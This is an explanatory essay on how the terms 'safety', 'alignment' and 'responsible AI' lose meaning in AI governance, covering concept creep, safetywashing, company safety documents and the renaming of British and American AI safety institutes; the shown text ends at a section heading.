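# How "safety", "alignment" and "responsible AI" lose their meaning, and what that does to AI governance

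## What it means for a governance term to lose its meaning

AI governance consists of the laws, government institutes, technical standards and company policies that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of it depends on the terms "safety", "alignment" and "responsible AI", none of which has one agreed definition. "AI safety" can mean preventing any harm from an AI system or, far more narrowly, preventing AI from causing human extinction. "Alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue what people want, but speakers differ over whose wants count and which ones. "Responsible AI" tends to be a label for an organisation's own rules on matters such as fairness, privacy and oversight.

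Semantic dilution occurs when a word comes to cover so much that using it commits the speaker to little. A company can promise "safe" AI, or a legislature can demand it, without saying what would break the promise or the law. Practitioners have begun to treat this as a practical problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. It lists a harmonised vocabulary among the field's priorities, along with technical standards and a national deterrence strategy.

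Two American documents give "safety" very different meanings. In its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the White House called for "safe and effective systems" and focused on discrimination, over-broad use of data and independent audits. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, targeted AI models that could cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. Wang (2024) compared the two in *Contesting AI Safety* and concluded that a model could pass as safe under the bill but fail the Blueprint, and that a model that followed the Blueprint could still cause critical harm.

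Three technical terms come up often in AI governance documents. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; some laws define it by the amount of computation used to train it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

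Anyone who calls a word diluted is comparing it with an earlier meaning, and people disagree about which meaning of "AI safety" should be the baseline, so a change that some call dilution can be a repair to others. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its baseline from the engineering of safety-critical systems. It argues that AI developers have come to equate safety with a system meeting its makers' intent, though a system can meet a well-meant specification and still hurt people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a similar complaint and calls the change "revisionism". Researchers who worry most about extinction start from existential safety, the part of AI safety concerned with human extinction or permanent loss of control, so they see talk of rude chatbots as a departure from the original meaning. *What Is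 AI Safety?* (2025) considers a much wider conception, in which the field includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. By that standard, the people who treat some harms as marginal to AI safety have changed the word's meaning.

### Stretched, replaced, deleted, or tied to a number

Stretching is the best-studied of these changes. The psychologist Nick Haslam called the gradual widening of harm-related concepts "concept creep". Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) explain in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* that a concept creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases and horizontally when they apply it to new kinds of cases.

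Haslam's standard example is "bullying". In the 1970s the Norwegian psychologist Dan Olweus, who was studying children, defined it as intentional, repeated behaviour by someone with more power than the victim. Later users extended the word horizontally to adults in workplaces, to shunning, and to intimidation online. They also extended it to less severe acts, including ones that were unintentional, happened once, or targeted someone of equal or higher standing. In The Conversation in 2017, Haslam pointed to a survey that asked young women whether they had experienced bullying but didn't define it. A "yes" in that survey shows little more than that the respondent felt bullied. Haslam worried that a word covering nearly everything unpleasant that people do to one another barely distinguishes one kind of behaviour from another.

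In AI, vertical creep would extend "safety" from mass death to less severe harms, such as an insulting reply, and horizontal creep would extend it to different kinds of harm, such as discrimination in hiring. Discrimination is not a mild form of extinction risk, so a critic who treats every widening as a lowering of standards confuses the two. The reverse also occurs. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* (2023) notes that when a concept comes to exclude its less severe cases, Haslam's scheme counts this as contraction, not creep. A government that used "safety" only for biological weapons would have narrowed the term, whatever the merits of the policy.

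Creep has benefits. Once "abuse" included neglect, people could name neglect as a wrong and ask for a remedy. Haslam and his co-authors weigh this against the risk that severe harms come to look trivial. They also report a meta-analysis of studies in which the same people were diagnosed under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual, from 1980 to 2013. It found no general loosening of the criteria, although those for some disorders, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, did loosen. Written criteria may therefore resist creep better than everyday usage does. This is weak evidence about AI terms, though, because a professional body controls the psychiatric manual, while nobody controls the definition of "AI safety".

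Stretching a word harms understanding less than critics think, according to Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*. Speakers can always add a qualifier, and Spanish speakers, who use *dedos* for both fingers and toes, do not confuse them. But a wider word does change where attention and money go, and Kitsik describes two main mechanisms, emotion and commitment. A phrase like "sexual harassment" can stir people into attending to whatever it labels, though she doubts that this works reliably. Commitment works even on people who are not stirred. For example, a university that has publicly vowed to act on sexual harassment is led to prioritize whatever people come to call by that name. "Safety" is also on her list of words, and an AI company with a safety budget is in the same position as the university. If filtering offensive jokes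 counts as safety work, critics of offensive jokes gain a claim on the budget, and the company gains a cheap way to spend it. Kitsik's argument about understanding also depends on speakers wanting to be understood, and a company making a promise may prefer to leave the qualifier out.

Replacing a term is easier to see than stretching its meaning, since the wording of the document changes, but readers may take the new word for a synonym. People often use "accountability" and "transparency" interchangeably, for example. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a standard account from public administration, holds that transparency falls short of accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular body. A company that once promised to be accountable and now promises to be transparent no longer promises that anybody will judge it. Replacing a term can also make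 a commitment more precise.

Deletion, where a word is removed and not replaced, is easier still to detect, because anyone can compare the two versions of the text. Stretching is harder to detect because the text may stay identical for years while the people who wrote it come to mean something else by it. Readers can't tell from a deletion alone whether an organisation's conduct has changed, since it may still be doing the work the word described. An organisation can also stop that work without removing the word.

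A term can also stay in every document while in practice it comes to mean a score, in AI usually a benchmark score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that weak construct validity, where a benchmark's tasks are a poor measure of what they stand for, can lead to policies without solid evidence behind them. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many of the scores correlate highly with the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. On such a benchmark, a developer can report progress on safety just by building a bigger model.

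Lawmakers can make the same mistake without a benchmark. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule's key term is, or becomes, a poor proxy for the rule's purpose. One of its examples is the American export control on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which began with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries.

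### Lying, washing and useful vagueness

A statement can be a lie only if it is definite enough to be false. A company lies if it says that an outside laboratory tested its model when none did. But once "safe" has been diluted until it has no settled meaning, the company can call its model "safe" without needing to lie, because a critic would have trouble saying what the lie was.

Washing is closer to dilution. The term is modelled on greenwashing, which means giving a better impression of environmental performance than the facts support. In *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2022) proposed the AI counterpart for people who present themselves or their projects as friendlier to alignment than they are. His example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence".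 Scholl may not have coined the word, although later use suggests he did. A reader replied that "safety-washing" had been common talk in AI ethics circles in 2018, and Scholl answered that he had searched beforehand and found little.

Scholl did not think everyone who washes is insincere. He compared washing to the hotel signs that ask guests to reuse towels: they probably do a little good, some managers surely mean them, and hotels would still care less about water if it were cheaper. Washing, then, is something particular people do to an audience, knowingly or half-knowingly, and it works only while the word still impresses that audience. It can cause dilution, the word's loss of meaning, which *Beware safety-washing* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts first among the harms. But sincere researchers can also dilute a word when each extends it a little to cover a harm they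 care about.

A commenter on that forum post objected that "safety-washing" may become a way to attack people with different priorities. An outsider can look up a company's carbon emissions or inspect its farms, but nobody knows what the correct approach to AI safety is. The post had listed as a typical tactic companies saying "safety" when they mean unbiased and inoffensive output, which the commenter thought was plainly relevant to safety. The author accepted the danger but replied that it still matters whether a team works on bias because bias is bad or because it is easier than the problem the public has in mind. The objection is strong against anyone who calls a rival research programme fake, but much weaker when a company has claimed a measurable improvement, because an outsider can then ask what the measurement tracks.

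Some vagueness is useful, and one school of thought would count the vagueness of "AI safety" as an example. The idea comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The museum's scientists, amateur collectors, patrons and university administrators wanted different things from the same specimens and the same part of California, yet the museum flourished. "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation", Star and Griesemer wrote. The groups shared "boundary objects", which were loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and robust enough for all of them to recognise. Wang argues that "AI safety" works the same way. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the word "safety" for issues as different as civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity, and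 Wang reads it as an artefact of several communities, each with its own idea of safety. On this view, a single official definition would exclude harms that matter to some of these communities, and disagreement over the word is a legitimate part of politics.

The argument works well for coalitions, summits and research programmes, but it is less reassuring about promises. In the original study, boundary objects were weakly structured in common use and strongly structured at each site. Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, also wrote detailed rules for collecting and describing specimens, and Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to these standard methods as well as the boundary objects. Loose shared terms worked there because people used them alongside strict local procedures. Where "AI safety" has no strict local version, the museum's success is no reason to expect the same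 result.

### From a word to a sanction

Bovens complains that "accountability" has become a dustbin for good intentions, so he defines it narrowly. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences. If no consequences are possible, he argues, there is only a non-committal supply of information. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) from NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes a similar process for AI, in which information feeds into independent evaluation, and evaluation into consequences, including for unfounded claims.

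A governance term is written into a mandate or promise, which someone then turns into a test. The test produces a finding, and the finding supports a sanction. Suppose a statute requires frontier models to be "safe" before release but doesn't define the word. The regulator has to choose a test based on which harms "safe" covers. An examiner then reports that a model gave usable help with a cyberattack in 12 of 100 attempts, and the developer replies that the statute means safe for ordinary users. According to the Institute for Law & AI's review, judges in many jurisdictions give a legal term its widely shared ordinary meaning, which may differ from the meaning experts had in mind. A fine would depend on the judge's reading, which the developer could not have known in advance.

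No judge decides what a voluntary promise means, so its wording matters more. If a company promises "we will release only safe models" and a customer comes to harm, it can say that it meant an acceptable level of risk. If a researcher extracts dangerous instructions from a model, the company can say that nobody uses the product like that. It could also say that "safe" meant safer than the previous version. Each answer fits the wording, so no event clearly breaks the promise.

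Suppose a company instead promised that, before each release, a named outside laboratory would ask the model a fixed set of 200 questions about making pathogens more dangerous and publish the score. The company would not release a model that answered more than 40 correctly. It would clearly break this promise if it released a model that scored 41, released one the laboratory had never tested, or kept the score from being published. An outsider could establish any of these breaches without knowing what anyone at the company intended.

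The exact promise has drawbacks. It covers pathogens but not fraud, so a company could keep it to the letter and still sell a dangerous product. Forty may be the wrong number, or may become wrong as models change, like the threshold for high-performance computers. A proven breach may also bring the company only embarrassment, though Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence. A general duty of safety can cover harms that no drafter foresaw, provided that some body has the authority to decide, case by case, what the duty requires. A general word without such a body to interpret it is the weakest arrangement.

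Five questions help in judging whether a particular use of "safety", "alignment" or "responsible AI" has lost its meaning:

- What was the baseline? An accusation of dilution that names no earlier meaning is only a complaint about usage.
- Who changed the meaning? It may have been a company's lawyers, a legislature, a benchmark's designers, or a great many speakers with no plan at all.
- Who gained? A gain does not prove a motive, as the hotel towels show, but it tells an investigator where to look.
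- Who can check? A claim that only the company's own staff can test differs from one that an outsider with access can test.
- What counts as a breach? Somebody should be able to describe, before the fact, an event that would break the promise or the rule.

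## "Safety" in AI research and company documents

"AI safety" has three main candidates for a baseline meaning: the definition safety engineers use, the concern about human extinction that spread the phrase among AI researchers, and what the public expects when somebody calls a product safe.

### Three baselines

Safety engineers work on aircraft, railway signals, nuclear plants and other systems that can kill people when they fail. According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), the field's dominant definition is that a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm to human health, property or the environment. Since engineers can rarely remove all risk, somebody has to judge how much is acceptable, and the answer varies between industries and uses.

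*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* distinguishes safety from meeting a specification, using the example of a self-driving car. Its designers require it to get into the correct lane before a turn, but a car that always did so could still cause a crash by cutting in. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

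*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) rejects the idea of keeping risk below a tolerable level and instead sets the goal of avoiding losses in every foreseen state of a system and its surroundings. But it shares other engineers' view that a safety claim is meaningless without a context of use.

David Krueger, an AI researcher and a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, belongs to the existential-risk community and has written a short history of its vocabulary. By his account, people who feared that AI might cause human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He says they let it also cover more ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, to make their main concern look more legitimate. One of his examples is the 2016 research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *What Is AI Safety?* quotes the agenda's description of its subject, which refers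 to "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of real-world systems and doesn't mention extinction.

Krueger thinks the plan partly worked. The field gained researchers who said they worked on AI safety but not on existential safety. His community had popularised the term "existential safety" to counter the same dilution that had seemed useful a few years earlier. He believes "AI safety" is now often shorthand for existential safety again, although it also covers more. This is one participant's recollection, and he presents the motive as his own reading, but the account is awkward for a member of that community to give, which makes it more credible. If he is right, people concerned specifically with existential risk were among the first to broaden the term.

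The public's everyday sense of "safety" is harder to pin down. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported that 94 per cent of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, but only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reported a poll of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach and 86 per cent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

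People evidently expect a lot of protection when something is called safe, but these figures don't show which harms they have in mind. The comparison with aviation suggests death and injury, but when the Australian survey asked what stops people from using AI, the most common answer was privacy, at 57 per cent. The article also compares two different kinds of risk, the chance of dying on a single flight (about 1 in 30 million) and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (forecast at 2 to 12 per cent).

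Recent technical definitions don't exactly match any of the three baselines. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that act through software tools, adopts a definition of safety as avoiding unintended harm to "individuals, environments, or institutions". This adds institutions to the engineers' list. The word "unintended" also seems to exclude harm that a user asks for, such as help with a weapon. The networking company Cisco (2025) complains that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define "AI safety" inconsistently. Its own framework ties safety to behaviour "aligned with human values and ethics", which is close to the usage safety engineers object to.

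### How far the word has crept

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, use the engineering definition of safety as their baseline for measuring the change, for three reasons. First, many writers already treat AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, and researchers borrow its methods. Second, international standards for cars and industrial equipment, which increasingly contain AI, use the definition. Third, engineers broadly agree on what it means, which makes departures from it easy to see. They then look for creep in both of Haslam's directions, horizontal and vertical.

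They find two large horizontal additions to the meaning of "safety": systemic injustice and extinction. On the first, a discussion paper published for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain listed bias, unfairness and disruption to labour markets among the societal harms relevant to safe AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government for an expansive definition, and its own list of harms included poor labour practices in the AI supply chain. On the second, the European Network for AI Safety, for instance, describes the field as protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI. By the engineers' standard, existential safety is also a case of concept creep, so its advocates cannot use that standard to object only to the inclusion of bias and offensive speech.

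The vertical creep concerns health. Engineers have long counted death, burns and severe psychological injury as harms, and they study how a cluttered cockpit display can overload a pilot. AI safety researchers have lowered the threshold to include low mood, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. Some have proposed safety benchmarks that cover offensive language and sexual content, partly because these may affect users' wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli say they don't mean to trivialise these harms, some of which may be mild for most people but serious for a vulnerable user.

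Fearnley and Habli argue that the definition of safety widened mainly because the technology changed, though they allow that political motives play a part too. Older nuclear plants were largely closed systems, and the ways they could fail were well understood. A chatbot talks to millions of people about almost anything and adapts to each of them, so it can do kinds of damage that older machines could not.

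They see two benefits in a wider concept of safety. It encourages risk managers to look beyond a model's data and design to the people who use it, and to notice how harms interact. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If "safe" might refer to crashes, discrimination or depression, the developer has to say which harms the argument covers. But unless someone demands a safety case, a developer can call a system safe without specifying any harms.

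The problems they describe are quarrels between research communities, an overloaded discipline and more opportunity for safetywashing. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli decline to call the expansion progress or regress. They warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept useless in practice, but that sticking strictly to the old definition could miss real harms.

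The paper's evidence is a set of selected quotations, which show that people use the word in all these ways but not how often. The paper is also partly comparing two professions, whereas Haslam's account of bullying followed one concept over several decades. An engineer who certifies a train today can still use "safety" much as before. According to a note in the paper, it tracks differences between contexts as well as changes over time.

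*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78 per cent of the papers on AI ethics, which covers issues such as discrimination and privacy.

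Much of that contrast follows from the sorting rules. The models had to put each paper in a single class, and the rules placed discrimination under ethics, and misuse, loss of control and catastrophe under safety. Another of Silva's findings is harder to attribute to those rules. Only three of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Governments and institutes may have broadened the meaning of "safety", but researchers who study racial harm have mostly not adopted the term.

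The two groups also seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The exact figure depends on the keyword lists they used to sort the papers. Still, the people who publish under the name "AI safety" remain a fairly distinct group, even though the term can be very broad in a summit declaration.

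### What three companies write about safety

Companies have more freedom than researchers to define "safety" because they can publish without peer review. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for "harm", "responsibility", "trust", "safety", "transparency", "accountability" and "mitigation", and took the top 25 relevant results per company, finishing in July 2025. The collection contained 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help or research documents.

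The researchers used critical discourse analysis to study how each text's wording gives authority to some people and duties to others, and what it leaves out. This method doesn't test whether the statements are true. Two of the researchers developed labels for recurring themes, such as "developer responsibility" and "enforcement limitations", tried them independently on small batches of documents, and revised them. One researcher then labelled the whole collection, and the team compared the themes across companies.

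De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility widely but left accountability vague. In the study, responsibility means forward-looking duties, such as testing a model before release. The companies claimed many of these duties for themselves and assigned others to governments, outside experts and users. Google, for example, publishes a list of prohibited uses, which makes users responsible for part of the risk. Accountability, a concept the study takes from Bovens, concerns harm that has already happened. The documents rarely made clear who would face consequences for such harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law for AI, and Anthropic asked for regulation to be as "surgical" as possible.

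The documents also presented safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI wrote that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it releases systems gradually and learns from their use. Gradual release is reasonable engineering, since nobody can foresee everything that millions of users will try. But if a company promises only to keep learning, it can describe even a harmful release as part of its safety process.

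Some passages, however, appear to accept limits on the companies' power. Anthropic set out capability levels that trigger further precautions, and the companies expressed support for outside evaluation and some public transparency requirements. Google wrote that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be undemocratic. De and colleagues tend to read such statements as ways of building authority. They could also be sincere concessions, and the method cannot show which reading is correct.

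De and colleagues say that the interpretations in their small study cannot be generalised. They looked only at public documents from three companies, so the study reveals little about what happens inside the firms. They began with a broad idea of safety that included accountability and transparency, and searched for those words too, which partly explains the breadth of the material and limits what it shows about dilution. Their evidence supports the claim that company language about safety is loose on accountability, but they did not compare older documents with newer ones, so it cannot show that the language was ever tighter. Contracts and courts usually decide who pays for harm, so one would not expect a company to settle that question in a blog post.

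### One word for every harm, or several

Suppose a company wants to sell a general-purpose model. A bank will use it to screen loan applications, lonely teenagers will talk to it, and a malicious chemist may ask it for help making a nerve agent. A regulator with a legal duty to ensure that AI is "safe" would act quite differently depending on who is right about what the word covers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, told the technology journalist Albergotti (2024) that extinction and unfair loans should have different names because they are different problems. Albergotti agreed in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, and compared a broad AI safety agency to a workplace safety inspectorate that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He argued that no agency has the capacity for all of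 that. He also feared that grouping biological weapons with disputes over diversity in generated images would draw efforts against those weapons into partisan fights. Krueger later observed that opponents had used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss wider concerns about AI, and that the association led to some rebranding as "AI security".

A regulator that accepted this argument would test before release whether the model helps with nerve agents, and would leave the loans to banking supervisors. Its staff could specialise, and it would have a fairly clear question to answer. However, there might be no agency responsible for the teenagers. The argument also supports using separate names more strongly than it supports reserving "safety" for extinction. A law could use the existing terms "existential safety" and "fair lending".

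Yudkowsky went further and guessed that bias researchers were broadening the vocabulary to kill efforts to prevent extinction. In Krueger's history, the existential-risk community did some of the broadening itself, which makes Yudkowsky's guess less plausible as a full explanation. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, rejected the chronology. She told Albergotti that academic researchers, and later the teams that handle abuse on technology platforms, had always understood safe algorithms broadly, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute was narrowing the term. She and Yudkowsky may each be right about their own community's past.

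In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an article in *Science*, Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that making advanced AI safe also means reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. They proposed a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. American policy was similarly broad that autumn. Vice President Kamala Harris, quoted in Chen's *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), asked governments to address the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

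Under this view, the regulator would examine how the bank uses the model. It would ask which applicants the bank turned down, whether they could appeal, and whether an independent auditor had checked the results. It could measure some of this, for example by comparing approval rates between groups with similar finances, but it would struggle to say how much risk to democracy is too much. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint among engineers, that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague to build into a system. The loan example suggests that a broad definition does less harm when each harm it covers has its own test.

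*What Is AI Safety?*, by Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, gives the fullest philosophical defence of defining the field broadly. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, whatever people mean by the term now, and judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether using it would help to reduce harm from AI. They prefer to include all research aimed at preventing or reducing such harm, and compare this definition with two narrower ones, which limit the field to catastrophes from future systems or to the methods of safety engineering.

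On the first purpose, they argue that both limits separate work that belongs together. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained similar material, and techniques for controlling one can help with the other. A field limited to engineering would leave out philosophical work on whether capable AI systems would have reasons to seek power. Their own definition also excludes some work, including work on whether anyone has the right to exercise power through AI and work that seeks justice for people AI has already harmed.

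On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each using one of the definitions. The broad community ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The other two first exclude some projects because the harm is too small or too near, or because the method isn't engineering, so these communities should prevent less harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophes would be neglected by arguing that work on them would keep its priority if it prevented the most harm, but would no longer have priority automatically. They suspect that it does not prevent the most harm.

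This reasoning is nearly circular. A community that always picks the most useful projects will do better than one whose choices are restricted, but, as Kitsik's account of commitment suggests, a broad name doesn't make anyone choose well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice includes merging companies' separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. This could bring useful knowledge together, but it could also let a company cut one kind of work without anyone outside noticing.

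A regulator that followed Harding and Kirk-Giannini would put the bank, the teenagers and the nerve agent on one list and spend the most where it expected to prevent the most harm. To do that, it would have to compare many unfair refusals of credit with a tiny chance of mass death. Their definition requires this comparison but provides no method for making it. The company also couldn't use the definition to work out in advance what would count as a failure, because that would require a separate standard for each harm.

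### The engineering sense in defence

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, object to AI developers' use of "safety" for a different reason. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that this use displaces a stricter meaning that military and other critical systems already depend on. When a supplier uses safety engineers' terms without their methods, the officials who must approve a system may believe it meets standards it has never been tested against.

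Khlaaf and West take Chauncey Starr as their historical model. Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk that people normally accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate the risks and public institutions should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now do both, because no public body has set the acceptable level.

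They trace the change through two other terms, "safety case" and "red-teaming". In engineering, a safety case is an argument that a system meets an existing threshold. Google DeepMind's framework, they write, instead uses safety cases to help set targets. Other proposals would have developers show that a model will not cause "catastrophe" or "undermine" safety measures, but give those words no measurable meaning. In computer security, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. In AI, it usually means prompting a model to see whether it will produce harmful output, which reveals little about how a military unit would cope with the model's mistakes.

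Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned about general testing, because a high score on a broad set of tasks cannot establish that a model is fit to translate intercepted messages or select targets. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West report that Israeli forces have used general-purpose models in Gaza for transcription and translation that fed into targeting, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. If so, that is a grave failure of testing, but it does not show that a changed definition of "safety" caused the failure. An army in a hurry may skip tests even when it understands what they mean. Khlaaf and West infer that the change in wording affected approvals, and they do not document a case in which an official was misled.

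Khlaaf and West's recommendation is nevertheless the easiest to turn into a procedure. A regulator that adopted it would refuse to certify the general-purpose model as "safe". It would require the bank, and the company offering the chatbot to teenagers, each to define a setting, list what could go wrong there and show that the remaining risk fell below a publicly agreed threshold, which engineering standards often state as a failure rate. The chemist is harder to deal with because he is not a customer with an approved use, and he would choose whichever version of the model had the weakest controls. Khlaaf and West reply that misuse is an old problem, seen in nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and that evaluations of what a model can do cannot replace an analysis of hazards in use. But an analysis confined to approved uses would not show what the model could help him do, so the regulator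 would still have to test the model itself before the company released it.

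## The removal of "safety" from institutes, summits and OpenAI's mission

Governments adopted "AI safety" as an official name in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit and both Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. The title of the next summit, in May 2024, left out "safety", and in 2025 both governments removed the word from their institutes' names. Official documents show when the names changed, but it is harder to find out whether the work changed too.

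### The summits

The first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. It was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Action" and "impact" don't name a harm or a goal, so a government could hardly fail to achieve them.

At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The closing statement, which neither the United States nor Britain signed, did call for safe AI, but "safe" was one of seven adjectives in a list.

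Still, the summits' titles are weak evidence of their substance. At Seoul, after "safety" had been dropped from the title, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, a more specific commitment than anything governments had agreed at Bletchley Park. Later hosts also wanted to discuss investment, public services and poorer countries' access to the technology, so "safety summit" would not have described their agenda well.

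### The British institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had originally asked the institute to evaluate dangerous capabilities, the security of AI systems, loss of control and effects on society. The government now stressed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, for which the institute gained a new team. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

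Both statements can be true only if the institute had done little work on bias. That would fit Alondra Nelson's complaint the year before that the institute was narrowing the meaning of safety. If so, the new name described the staff's work better than the old one.

TechRadar distinguished "safety" from "security" by saying that safety also covers misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society. The institute kept some of that work. In December 2025 its researchers co-wrote a large study in *Science* of how chatbots change people's political opinions. But the new name doesn't fit accidents well, because security usually means protection against people who intend harm, while safety engineers deal mostly with accidents. If a design fault makes a hospital's AI system recommend the wrong dose, no attacker is involved, so "security" describes the problem poorly.

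### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the headline of the announcement, which is listed on the department's *AI Safety Institute* page.

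According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the body's primary role remained "more or less the same" after the renaming. The centre would still write guidance on the security of AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with companies and evaluate models for risks. The department said it should concentrate on risks related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

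The centre's purpose changed more than its tasks did. The old institute said in its published strategy that beneficial AI depends on AI safety. Lutnick said the new centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", and the department told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. If an evaluator must also promote an industry, its duties conflict when a test result would embarrass one of that industry's leading companies. Neither the centre's name nor the announcement makes clear which duty comes first.

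In his explanation, Lutnick accused others of misusing the term "national security", not "safety". He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but then used the term himself when he promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards".

The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)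 had relayed a report in October that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

The loss of the word "safety" doesn't explain all of this. The centre kept publishing evaluations after June 2025, and Congress didn't begin asking why they had stopped until August 2026. The centre also continues some technical work. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon, beyond what they could manage without it. But the public can't learn from guidance on running tests how any particular model performed.

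### The NIST consortium

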